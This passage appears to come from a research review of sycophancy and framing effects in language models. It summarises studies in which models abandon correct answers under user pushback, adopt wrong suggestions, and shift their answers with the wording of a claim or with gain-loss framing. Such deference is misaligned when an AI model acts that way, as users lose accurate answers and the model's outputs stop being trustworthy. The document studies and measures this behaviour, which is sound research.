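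Base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and almost never abandoned the firmest fifth of them. The finished models abandoned 6–52% of their firmest answers. If the user instead named a wrong alternative after the model had answered, the further-trained models adopted it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Several of them adopted it almost as often when their original answer was firm as when it was not.

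Preference training cannot explain all of this. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example answers gave way most often under the bare challenge, and preference training then made giving way less common. In OLMo 2, giving way became more common at every stage of training. The training data probably matter more than the method. In most families, further training also widened the gaps in influence between sources. Some of that widening may be a change of scale, since De Marez and colleagues found that training stretches log-odds in general.

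### Argument over several turns

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of correct yes-or-no answers over up to four turns. The questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. GPT-4o wrote messages promoting the wrong answer through repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. The researchers combined these with other tactics, such as attributing the message to an authority or a fellow group member, making it more polite, adding statistics, or telling the model that it had low self-esteem.

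With the basic messages, GPT-4o mini resisted on 84.0% of general-knowledge questions and 42.9% of medical ones. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, resisted on 4.3% and 1.5%. All six models were less resistant on medicine than on general knowledge, which would fit the hypothesis if they knew less about medicine. But the messages also differed between the two sets of questions, and the researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4o, rather than the models being tested, was confident about. Size did not reliably predict resistance. Qwen 2.5-7B resisted 49.3% of the time on average, compared with 32.5% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

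The added tactics had no consistent effect. Telling GPT-4o mini that it had low self-esteem cut its resistance on general knowledge from 84.0% to 64.5%, while attributing messages to an authority raised Mistral 7B's resistance from 8.9% to 27.4%.

In a second experiment, models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Those that started less confident were more likely to change their answers, and their confidence usually fell over several turns before they gave in. But asking for the rating lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. For Qwen 2.5-7B on hateful posts, resistance to the basic messages fell from 61.1% to 4.9%.

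Huang and colleagues suggest three reasons but don't test them. Rating its confidence may bring out doubts the model would not otherwise have expressed. The rating may have little connection to whatever keeps an answer stable, so stating it would not strengthen the answer the way it can in people. Or producing the rating may interfere with maintaining the answer. The last reason seems the least likely, because extra work should burden small models most, but the two least resistant ones, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, mostly became more resistant.

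The researchers also trained GPT-4o mini on 400 examples of resisting persuasion, which raised its resistance from 60.1% to 98.6%. An instruction to maintain correct answers achieved 95.0% without training. They checked that the trained model could still answer most of the questions correctly, but all the persuasive messages argued for wrong answers, so a model that ignored every argument would have done just as well.

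### Better and worse arguments on the same question

The tests that come closest to testing argument itself keep the question fixed and vary the quality of the argument, as Wood and colleagues did with their students. Few such tests exist for models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), in which models decided legal questions, reports suggestive evidence that the substance of legal arguments mattered, not only rhetorical skill. The effect was statistically significant in fewer than a third of the set-ups, though these included all four Claude models.

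Guo and colleagues varied the plausibility of the user's suggestion instead. They offered GPT-5.4 either the wrong answer it had chosen most often in earlier samples or the one it had chosen least often. It accepted the plausible suggestion more often, even on questions where its own answers had all agreed. This is sensible up to a point. But because the user gave no reasons, the result shows only that models respond to how likely a claim seems.

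Huang and Zhang varied the quality of the argument behind the model's own answer. They made it appear that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already solved an arithmetic problem, either with full working or with only the result. When the earlier answer was correct but had no working, pressure from the user increased the rate at which the model abandoned it by 17 to 32 percentage points. With full working, the increase was only 4 to 6 points.

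Reasoning that contained a planted error also helped to protect a wrong answer when the user disputed it. Sonnet 4.6 corrected this flawed reasoning in 57% of replies to one challenge and 38% to another, but abandoned sound reasoning in only 6% and 4%, so it could evidently tell the two apart, though not reliably. The protective effect of sound reasoning was less clear on new problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse effect when the user stated an opposing opinion.

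A fuller test could give strong and weak arguments for the same position to models with different amounts of knowledge about the topic. It could draw on the collection used in *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), which contains 30,497 arguments about 71 debatable propositions, labelled for stance and quality. Those propositions are matters of opinion, so researchers would also need factual questions to tell whether a model was right to change its answer.

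### Questions the model already got right

Most sycophancy tests use only questions that the model first answered correctly. This avoids counting a lucky correction as a failure, but it also removes much of the difference in knowledge that the hypothesis is about. A model that knows half of medicine and one that knows nearly all of it are both tested only on questions they answered correctly.

It can also make knowledge seem more protective than it is, because some right answers are guesses. Suppose one model knows 40% of the answers to a four-option test, another knows 90%, and both guess the rest. About 27% of the first model's right answers will be guesses, compared with 3% of the second's. If both models abandon 20% of the answers they know and 80% of their guesses, the first will abandon 36% of its right answers and the second 22%. The second model looks more resistant, even though both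 abandon the answers they know at the same rate.

Lee's results allow a rough comparison of fields within the same model. The table shows outcomes of the "Are you sure?" challenge with long replies on questions from many academic subjects (MMLU) and on school science (ARC-Challenge). Questions in both sets had four options.

| Model | Questions | First answers right | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
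|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Academic subjects | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | School science | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Academic subjects | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | School science | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% |

The models abandoned fewer right answers and corrected slightly more wrong ones where they knew more. The best-informed students in Wood and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly, resisting weak arguments without becoming generally stubborn. But lucky guesses could explain part of the difference in abandoned answers, and school science questions may simply be easier to work out on a second try.

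Ma and colleagues' results point the other way. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 35.1% of questions about obscure subjects correctly and abandoned 60.1% of those answers under pressure. On numerical problems, it answered 61.0% correctly and abandoned 87.1% of those answers. The two sets of questions differ in much more than how well the model knows the subject, so this comparison is weaker than Lee's.

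A model can become much surer of its answers without knowing much more, so firmness cannot be used as a measure of knowledge here either. In the models that Yao and colleagues studied, training after the base stage made the preferred answer's lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on academic subjects changed by only a few points. None of these studies compared models that held the same right answer equally firmly but differed in how much else they knew about the field.

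## How the wording of a user's claim changes a model's answer

A user who tells a model that the capital of France "is definitely London" makes the same false claim as one who writes that it "might be London". Several recent experiments keep the claim the same and vary its wording. They come closest to comparing argument with framing directly, because they measure both how much a claim changes a model's answers on average and how much that effect depends on the wording.

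### Nineteen ways to make a false claim

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, distinguished 19 kinds of wording along four dimensions:

- Form (seven kinds) is the grammatical shape of the claim, such as a plain statement, a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France") or a question ("Isn't London the capital of France?").
- Evidentiality (three kinds) is where the claim supposedly comes from: an authority, another person's belief, or hearsay.
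- Epistemic stance (two kinds) is how sure the speaker sounds.
- Tone (seven kinds) includes formal, sarcastic and poetic language, and the way adults talk to small children.

Du, Wastl and colleagues put 3,462 false claims into each of the 19 wordings and gave them to 18 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. After each claim, they asked the model whether the true answer was right and, separately, whether the false one was. They counted only facts for which the model had answered both questions correctly without the claim, and dropped two models that knew too few facts.

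Across the remaining 16 models, claims were more persuasive than a random ranking would predict when they were worded as child-directed speech ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions or emotional appeals. They were less persuasive when worded as counterfactuals, reports of someone's belief, hedged claims or questions. Because the test compared ranks, it shows that some wordings were fairly consistently more persuasive than others, but it doesn't show how large the differences were.

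Some of the effect of wording comes from reading the sentence correctly. "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so a model that reads it correctly can still answer Paris. "Suppose London is the capital of France" is a request to answer as if that were true. But a careful reader would take the sarcastic "Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France" as a denial, and sarcasm was not among the significantly unpersuasive wordings.

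### Right and wrong suggestions

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions with short, checkable answers. A user suggested an answer in one of 21 wordings. The wordings varied the user's expertise and confidence, the source of the answer, whether the user or the AI had more authority, the social pressure, the stakes, whether the user could still change a submitted answer, and whether "I" or "we" held the opinion.

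The study separates cases by whether the model's first answer was right and whether the user's suggestion was right, instead of reporting a single flip rate. The table shows how often answers changed between right and wrong, averaged over models and nine topics.

| First answer | User suggests the right answer | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.5% become wrong | 19.5% become wrong |
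| Wrong | 52.8% become right | 9.6% become right |

The study's other two measures, the shares of right and wrong answers that stayed that way, give the same information in reverse. The 4.5% is a useful control because in those cases the user had endorsed the model's own correct answer, so some of the changes that follow a wrong suggestion would probably have happened anyway.

The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had a far larger effect than any other. When X was wrong, accuracy fell to 28%, which was 29 percentage points below accuracy with no suggestion. The next strongest wording, which attributed the answer to an unnamed expert, lowered it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues describe the "we" wording as presenting the opinion as shared between user and model, but acknowledge that it may change the task. The second explanation seems better, because the user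 says what "we" think and then asks what "we" think, which makes X a correct answer to the question as asked. The effect was much smaller when the prompt kept "We think the answer is X" but ended with "What do *you* think the answer is?"

Of the other features, the user's confidence and the source of the answer mattered most. Attributing the answer to ChatGPT had less influence than attributing it to an expert. The user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. Accuracy varied by at most two points depending on whether users said they were experts in the area, experts in something else, or not experts.

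### The SWAY score

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure the effect of wording on questions that have no agreed answer. The procedure for a set of debate questions is:

1. Ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Do video games make kids smarter?", and add "It is certainly the case."
2. Ask it again, but add "It is certainly not the case."
3. Repeat this for 500 questions, and work out how often the model says yes with each addition.
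4. Take the logarithm of the ratio:

S = log₁₀[(P(yes | nudged towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes | nudged towards no) + τ)]

The constant τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. If a model says yes 60% of the time when nudged towards yes and 30% when nudged towards no, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of 0 means the nudges made no difference, and a negative score means the model moved away from the user's view.

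On moral disputes from Reddit, average scores for six models ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to agreeing about 1.3 and 3.3 times as often. Scores generally rose as the user went from "maybe" to "probably" to "certain", but the grammar of the sentence could matter more. On a debate question, Sonnet said yes about 15 times as often when the user said "It is certainly the case" as when the user said it was certainly not. With "isn't it?" or "is it?" on the end, Sonnet said yes only about a third as often.

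Extreme scores should be read with caution because a single trial can change them substantially. Mistral scored 5.97 when told to consider that one of two responses was "certainly" better. With τ at one millionth, this means it chose that response about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away. If Mistral had chosen that response once in 500 trials when nudged away, the score would have been about 2.7.

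The score also depends on which answer the researchers count. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time under one nudge and 80% under the other. The score is log₁₀(90/80), or 0.05, if they count yes, but log₁₀(20/10), or 0.30, if they count no. The difference in log-odds is 0.81 either way, which makes it a better measure for comparing models that lean in different directions.

### Reducing the effect, and the cost

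Bhalla and Gligorić first tried telling models not to be sycophantic, which reduced sycophancy in some models but increased it in Llama 4 Scout. They then had models work through five questions: what the user's remark suggests, what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, which side general knowledge favours, what the answer would be without the remark, and what the final answer is. The prompt included ten worked examples. The final answer agrees with the user in five of them and disagrees in the rest, so a model that copied the examples would not simply learn to contradict users.

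On debate questions with the most confident wordings, Llama scored 0.06 under this procedure and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.02, but Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to move away from the user's view, and the procedure pushed it further, to −0.37. It therefore said yes less than half as often when the user said yes as when the user said no. The procedure also makes every prompt and answer longer.

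A more serious drawback would be the model becoming less responsive to evidence, which Shapira and colleagues and Ma and colleagues found with other ways of reducing sycophancy. Bhalla and Gligorić tested Claude Sonnet on 100 debate questions by adding a paragraph of evidence for or against. While using the five questions, Sonnet answered yes 42–43% of the time without evidence, 57–59% with supporting evidence and 28–32% with opposing evidence, so it clearly still responded to evidence. But they did not measure how much the same paragraphs would have changed its answers without the five questions, so some responsiveness may have been lost.

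### Questions and statements

A simpler remedy is to turn the user's claim into a question. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, each in 11 versions. For example, they reworded "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that ...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that ..."), and added negated and third-person versions. AI judges scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults.

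Models showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, and sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher when the user expressed a statement, belief or conviction instead. Convictions drew slightly more sycophancy than beliefs, and both drew much more than plain statements. "I believe" had a larger effect than "the user believes". Having models rewrite the user's claim as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic.

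The gap between questions and statements is partly built into the measure, because a reply can't flatter or excessively agree with an opinion nobody has expressed. The scores also don't show whether the model reached a different conclusion. A reply that opens with "That's a thoughtful observation" and then gives the same balanced assessment would score higher. The study is therefore better evidence about the manner of replies than about framing effects as defined here.

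### Tag questions

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) had 106 models answer only yes or no, which avoided the need for AI judges. The 20 items were personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, each with two options. The user asked about each option with a neutral question, a statement ending in "right?", or a statement ending in "maybe?". Asking about both options cancelled out any preference the model had between them. The table shows how often models agreed.

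| Form of the neutral question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names listed first | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

With the first form, 103 of the 106 models agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?", by an average of 27.3 points. Part of this gap could come from a difference in meaning, since a model may read the "maybe?" version as asking only whether the name is a possible winner, and say yes to both names. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" is less open to that reading, and its gap was smaller but still 20.6 points.

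Newer models agreed less often when the user added "right?" Compared with the neutral question in the first row, adding "right?" made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 points more often and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. This trend depends on which neutral question is used for comparison, and it disappeared when that question was "Should I go with Luna?" When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models, so the trend doesn't reflect a general resistance to the user's preferences.

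Parikh declares that Claude models helped run the tests, build the analysis and draft the paper, and that several Claude models are subjects of the study. This is unlikely to have affected the counts much, because the prompts were fixed and the yes-or-no replies were matched automatically. A more important limitation is that the counts can't distinguish a model that rates Luna a poor choice from one that answers no to avoid choosing.

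### Does the wording carry evidence?

People who say they are certain are probably right more often than people who say they are guessing, and a sensible listener would take this into account. Bhalla and Gligorić therefore go too far when they argue that a user's certainty adds no evidence, so a model that responds to it is giving in to pressure.

Suppose that users who say they are certain are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, while those who say they are unsure are right 55% of the time. A user tells a model that is 70% confident in "yes" that the answer is "no". If the user's information is independent of the model's, the model should lower its confidence in "yes" to about 37% when the user claims to be certain, but only to about 66% when the user claims to be unsure. It should therefore change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second, even though the claim is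 the same. If the model had started at 99%, its confidence should fall only to about 96% even when the user claims to be certain. The user's wording can therefore justify different answers when the model is unsure, but rarely when it is already highly confident.

Phrases such as "An expert in this area said", "according to the World Factbook" and "I am very sure" are evidence about how likely a claim is to be true, which weakens several of the results. Shapira and colleagues found that models also follow a source more when the prompt gives it a better record of accuracy. Ma and colleagues gave models identical text introduced either as "a reference note" or with "I think". Qwen3-8B corrected 53.7% of its mistakes after the note and 40.0% after the user's version. Some difference is reasonable, because a reference note is usually more reliable than a user's recollection.

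Other results are harder to explain as a response to evidence. Seo and colleagues found almost no difference between the effects of "I'm an expert in this area" and "I'm not an expert in this area", though the first should count for more. Talking to a model as if it were a small child gives it no reason to believe that London is the capital of France. On the Reddit disputes, all three Claude models that Bhalla and Gligorić tested responded more strongly when told to "consider" that someone was certainly in the wrong than when the user was certain of it. "I believe that couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" drew more sycophantic replies than the same sentence without "I believe", although it is, if anything, a weaker claim.

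The tag questions provide the strongest evidence of a framing effect beyond what the wording reveals about the user. "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "I've settled on Luna" both reveal that the user prefers Luna, which is relevant to what the user should name a cat. If models were responding only to that preference, both wordings should increase agreement, but in many recent models one lowered it and the other raised it.

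### Wording and how well the model knows the answer

Only Seo and colleagues break down their results by a measure close to how well a model knew the item. They graded each question by how many of three reference models could answer it. When users suggested wrong answers, the tested models abandoned 43.8% of their right answers on the hardest questions, 35.0% and 24.7% on the two middle levels, and 12.2% on the easiest. This supports the part of the hypothesis that says knowledge protects models against argument, at least when users state an opinion about a single fact without giving reasons.

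The subject of the question may also matter. Among the easiest questions, models abandoned 13–16% of their right answers about people, the arts and sports, compared with 9–11% for geography, history, science and religion. Seo and colleagues suggest that models' knowledge of particular people and works is less firm. However, some of the suggestions counted as wrong were debatable. When asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, for example, models often switched to a broader or narrower category than the expected one.

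It is less clear whether knowledge makes models more vulnerable to framing. When the suggestion was wrong, the difference between the "we" wording and the other versions of "I think" or "we think" was small on the hardest questions, largest on the second-easiest and still large on the easiest. This could mean that framing has more effect where models know more, but models also got few of the hardest questions right to begin with, so no wording could lower their accuracy much there. If the "we" wording also asks a different question, a model might report the wrong answer without being persuaded of it. When the suggestion was right, the trend reversed, and wording mattered most on the hardest questions, where accuracy had the most room to rise.

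Du, Wastl and colleagues found a similar pattern across models. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often, but the gaps between the four dimensions of wording tended to grow with size. The original hypothesis predicts this if size stands in for knowledge. However, the smallest Gemma model trained to follow instructions accepted almost every false claim, which left little room for wording to make a difference. If a small model follows two wordings 99% and 97% of the time, and a large one follows them 70% and 43% of the time, the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 27. In log-odds, the gap is about 1.1 for both models, so on that scale wording affects them equally.

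## Choices described in equivalent words

A user's tone or claimed certainty can give some evidence about whether the user is right. Equivalency frames give much less, because both wordings state the same facts. The options in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem are as follows.

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people are saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is |
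| Loss | 400 people die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do |

The gamble also saves 200 people on average, so counting lives gives no reason to prefer either programme. A cautious person can reasonably choose the sure programme, and someone who can't accept 400 certain deaths can reasonably gamble. Switching between them because the wording changed is much harder to defend. Yet in the original results, 72% chose the sure programme under the gain wording and 22% under the loss wording, which suggests that at least half of the respondents would have switched if they had seen both versions.

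The tie also makes the problem a demanding test for a language model, because even a slight effect of the wording can decide the choice when arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either option.

### Advice about the same odds

Real decisions are rarely exact ties, but often no calculation settles them either. In the advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model had to say whether a person should, for example, invest $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup, given a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. About a third of the recommendations changed between the gain and loss wordings. In 92% of those changes, "yes" under the gain wording became "uncertain" under the loss wording, or "uncertain" became "no", so the loss wording made the advice more cautious. It also raised the models' risk ratings, with the largest increase when the odds were poor (0.54 points on the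 five-point scale at a 20% chance of success, compared with 0.11 at 80%).

A changed answer does not by itself show a framing effect, because models often answer the same prompt differently when asked again. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p and "uncertain" otherwise, whatever the wording. Two of its answers will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% if p is 0.95 and 50% if p is 0.5. A researcher who tried each wording once could therefore report a 50% flip rate even though the wording had no effect.

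To measure this variation, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of their scenarios as conversational questions and asked three models each version three times. As noted earlier, answers disagreed 7.12% of the time within one wording and 34.32% between the two. The other four models have no such baseline. The original templates had produced a similar rate of change (36.8%), so the effect doesn't depend on their stilted wording.

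The same 32 scenarios were used to test two remedies. Telling models to work out both probabilities and disregard the wording reduced changes from 34.2% to 22.8%. Replacing the gain or loss sentence with one that gave both probabilities reduced them to 6.7%. This replacement made the two prompts identical, so the experiment was comparing repeated answers to one question, and a figure close to 7% was to be expected. The replacement is still a useful precaution for anyone who can rewrite a question before the model reads it, but the result doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to wording or gave better advice.

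### Extra information in the prompt

Wording might matter less when a model has more information about the options. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this with four choices modelled on the disease problem. The choices concerned an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and each had a gain and a loss version. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Reliability" and "Worst case". Each card had one line about each option. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models chose the safe option under the gain wording than under the loss wording.

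| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The researchers counted a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Just 2 of the 18 combinations with cards met that standard: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points. Some of the drop between no cards and two may also come from a change in the task, because models with cards answered in two steps instead of one.

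Most of the details the cards added counted against the gamble, giving it later results, extra side effects and wider damage if it failed. Without the cards, models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time under the gain wording, so the gap between the two wordings could shrink mainly through more safe choices under the loss wording. Any good reason to play safe would narrow the gap this way, even if the model remained just as sensitive to the wording. Suppose a model chooses the safe option 98% of the time under the gain wording and 50% under the loss wording. If the cards add 3 to the log-odds of the safe option in both cases, the figures become 99.9% and 95%. The gap falls from 48 points to 5, but the difference in log-odds stays at 3.9.

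Something like this seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all scenario versions, including paraphrases, its gap fell from 30 points without cards to 8 with four, but the estimated effect of the loss wording on the log-odds stayed at about −2.1. For GPT-4o-mini that effect grew from −4.1 to −7.1, though the second figure is unreliable because the model chose the safe option in every run with the gain wording.

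We would have learned little about domain knowledge even from neutral cards. The cards were part of the context, every model could open the same ones, and the study did not measure what the models already knew about epidemics or wildfires. The researchers also invented the details on the cards, so a model could not have learned them from training in epidemiology. A card that lists the gamble's side effects is closer to an argument than to domain knowledge.

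Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios, but there was no clear difference when they opened more. However, the students decided how many cards to open and always saw the gain scenarios first, so the comparison can't show that reading the cards protected them from framing.

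### Reasoning models and questions with an answer

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, some conversational and others that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It concluded that gain-loss framing hardly affects the reasoning models. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, but the gambles used in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* explain much of the difference.

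| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the loss versions, the same amounts are losses. Unlike the programmes in the disease problem, the options in each pair have different averages, so a model that calculates the averages will always find that one option is better. In the second pair, it should choose option A when the money is a gain and option B when it is a loss. Frontier reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 did almost exactly this. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal calculator, compared with less than 0.5 for the frontier conversational models.

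The loss versions are also not equivalent descriptions, because losing 3,500 is a different event from winning it. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it picks opposite options in the gain and loss versions. By that measure, a person who takes a certain 3,500 but gambles to avoid a certain loss of 3,500 is consistent. Yet this mixture of caution over gains and risk-taking over losses produces the framing effect in the disease problem. The study is good evidence that reasoning models calculate reliably, but it provides little evidence about what they do when the calculation ends in a tie.

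It also suggests a plausible source of the difference. Open models trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like calculators, while their conversational counterparts did not. Asking for a mathematical explanation was no substitute for this training. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the ideal calculator, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back.

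Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) found similar evidence in *More or Less Wrong*. They gave six models 300 short problems about whether one person's total time, spending or number of actions was more than, less than or equal to another's. Wrong answers tended to shift toward whichever of the words "more", "less" and "equal" appeared in the prompt. The shift was generally smaller for the larger model in each family and for models that reasoned before answering. Some prompts did more than reword the problem, since "Person A often spends more" is a hint about the answer, though a misleading one if the totals show otherwise.

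Reasoning seems to help less when no formula can give the answer, such as when deciding whether a 40% chance of success justifies a risky treatment or a lawsuit. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, but in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment it changed its advice in 32.6% of cases. GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4%, more often than the much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini (29.2%). On the conversational questions, Gemini changed its advice only 14.1% of the time, compared with 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini, so reasoning may still reduce the effect. The study of information cards can't show whether it does, because it included no reasoning models and ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning step off.

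### Famous problems

The disease problem probably appears many times in models' training data, so it is a poor guide to how they handle unfamiliar choices. With cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak with the sure programme worded as "400 people will die for certain", where the rates were 73% and 66%. Without the outbreak scenarios, the gap with cards was at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and 3 for GPT-4o.

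The two models may have been repeating a familiar pattern of human answers or reacting to the mention of deaths, which the other scenarios lacked. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which explanation was right. Memorisation could also hide a framing effect, since a model trained on the textbook explanation may have learned to give the same answer both times. But memorisation can't explain the whole disagreement between studies. Without cards, every model in the study showed a gap of at least 23 points both in the original scenarios and in the versions with the wording reversed, and three of the four topics did not involve disease.

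### Decisions with clear rules

The strongest evidence of stability comes from decisions that follow written rules. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, asked eight models to decide loan applications, grade appeals and the priority of emergency patients. In one case, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672, so the right decision was to refuse. One version of the prompt added a harrowing account of the applicant's housing problems, and another added a neutral passage of similar length. Across nine cases, the emotional story changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4).

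The models were not simply ignoring what they read. When the researchers changed a decisive fact, such as raising the credit score to 700, the models gave the correct new decision 82% of the time, with most failures in two of the grade appeals. Seven of the eight also obeyed a one-line instruction to approve the case regardless of the rules. The result survived several attempts to break it:

- Without any instruction to ignore the story, the shift was +1.0 points.
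- When the story appeared among the admissible facts and the rule against considering it was gone, the shift was +2.4 points (interval −1.1 to +5.8).
- With unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723, the shift was +0.2 points, so the models weren't relying on memorised cut-offs.
- For two reasoning models, the shift was −1.4 points, though the interval ran from −9.3 to +6.5.

This is a convincing result about emotional stories in rule-bound cases. It doesn't contradict the gain-loss studies, because the story and the neutral passage did not describe the same facts. Chun and Elkins compare their result with framing effects in people, including the shift of about 50 points in the disease problem, and put the effect in models at roughly a hundredth of the human one. But the people in those studies had different tasks. Under the rules, a credit score of 672 determines the decision on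 a loan application, whereas the expected number of deaths doesn't determine which option to choose in the disease problem.

Clear rules also make a framing effect hard to see. Suppose a model would refuse the loan 99.9% of the time. A story that lowered the log-odds of refusal by 1 would reduce that to 99.7%, a change far too small for this experiment to detect. As in Huang's formula for yes-no bias, the same shift in log-odds has a visible effect only when the model is close to undecided. Chun and Elkins tried three cases without a clear answer, where the average shift was +2.3 points. In one, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the shift was +8.2 points. Both intervals included zero, but they were too wide to rule out an effect that would matter to applicants.

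These studies suggest that wording matters most when neither a calculation nor a rule determines the answer. Reasoning helps a model find an answer that exists, and a clear rule supplies one, but neither helps much when two options are equally good or when the model is advising someone whose priorities it doesn't know.

### When the wording matters to other people

A rewording that seems equivalent can also be relevant to the decision. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave models from eight families a life-or-death vote. Anyone who chose option A would survive, and anyone who chose option B would survive only if enough others chose it too. One wording began with the guarantee for A. The other emphasised that everyone would survive if most people chose B, and it raised the share of models' votes for B by 18 (Grok) to 90 (Claude) percentage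 points.

These figures are rough, because each model voted only five times per wording. The differences between wordings are also hard to interpret as mistakes, because whether B is safe depends on what others choose, and the others are presumably reading the same text. A voter who expects the second wording to attract people to B has more reason to choose B too. In the disease problem, the outcome does not depend on how anyone else reads it.

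### Mixed reviews and model size

*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) is the most direct comparison of models with people on ordinary language. Its dataset, WildFrame, contains 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements from Amazon reviews. GPT-4 added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each, as in "I love it! But it's too expensive". Five people and eleven models then judged whether the result was positive or negative overall.

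Every model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher. A positive clause added to a complaint swayed people and all but one of the models more than a negative clause added to praise did. In the Llama and Mistral families, larger models resembled people more closely, but in the Gemma family the larger model resembled them less. The correlation rose with successive GPT models, from 0.52 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini.

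The added clause is new information, however, and a sensible reader should take into account that a product is too expensive. Lior and colleagues use a deliberately broad definition of framing that includes such additions, so their results are closer to emphasis frames or plain evidence than to equivalency frames. A higher correlation also doesn't mean a larger effect, because a model could change its judgment twice as often as people do and still correlate highly with them if it changed most often on the same sentences.

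Results on stereotypes also vary with size in no simple way. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DEFRAME*, used questions about two people from different social groups, where the text gave too little information to choose between them and the right answer was "unknown". They compared negatively worded questions with neutral or positive ones, using a bias score from −100 to 100. On questions about disability, the difference between the two wordings was as follows:

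| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 41.4 (3 billion parameters) | 12.3 (8 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 35.2 (3 billion) | 4.3 (14 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 6.4 (4 billion) | 26.6 (12 billion) |

On questions about race, the trend in Gemma reversed, and the difference fell from 12.2 to 2.1. Some wordings that the researchers treat as equivalent differ in meaning. Someone could deny that men are more rational than women and still believe, without contradiction, that women are more emotional than men.

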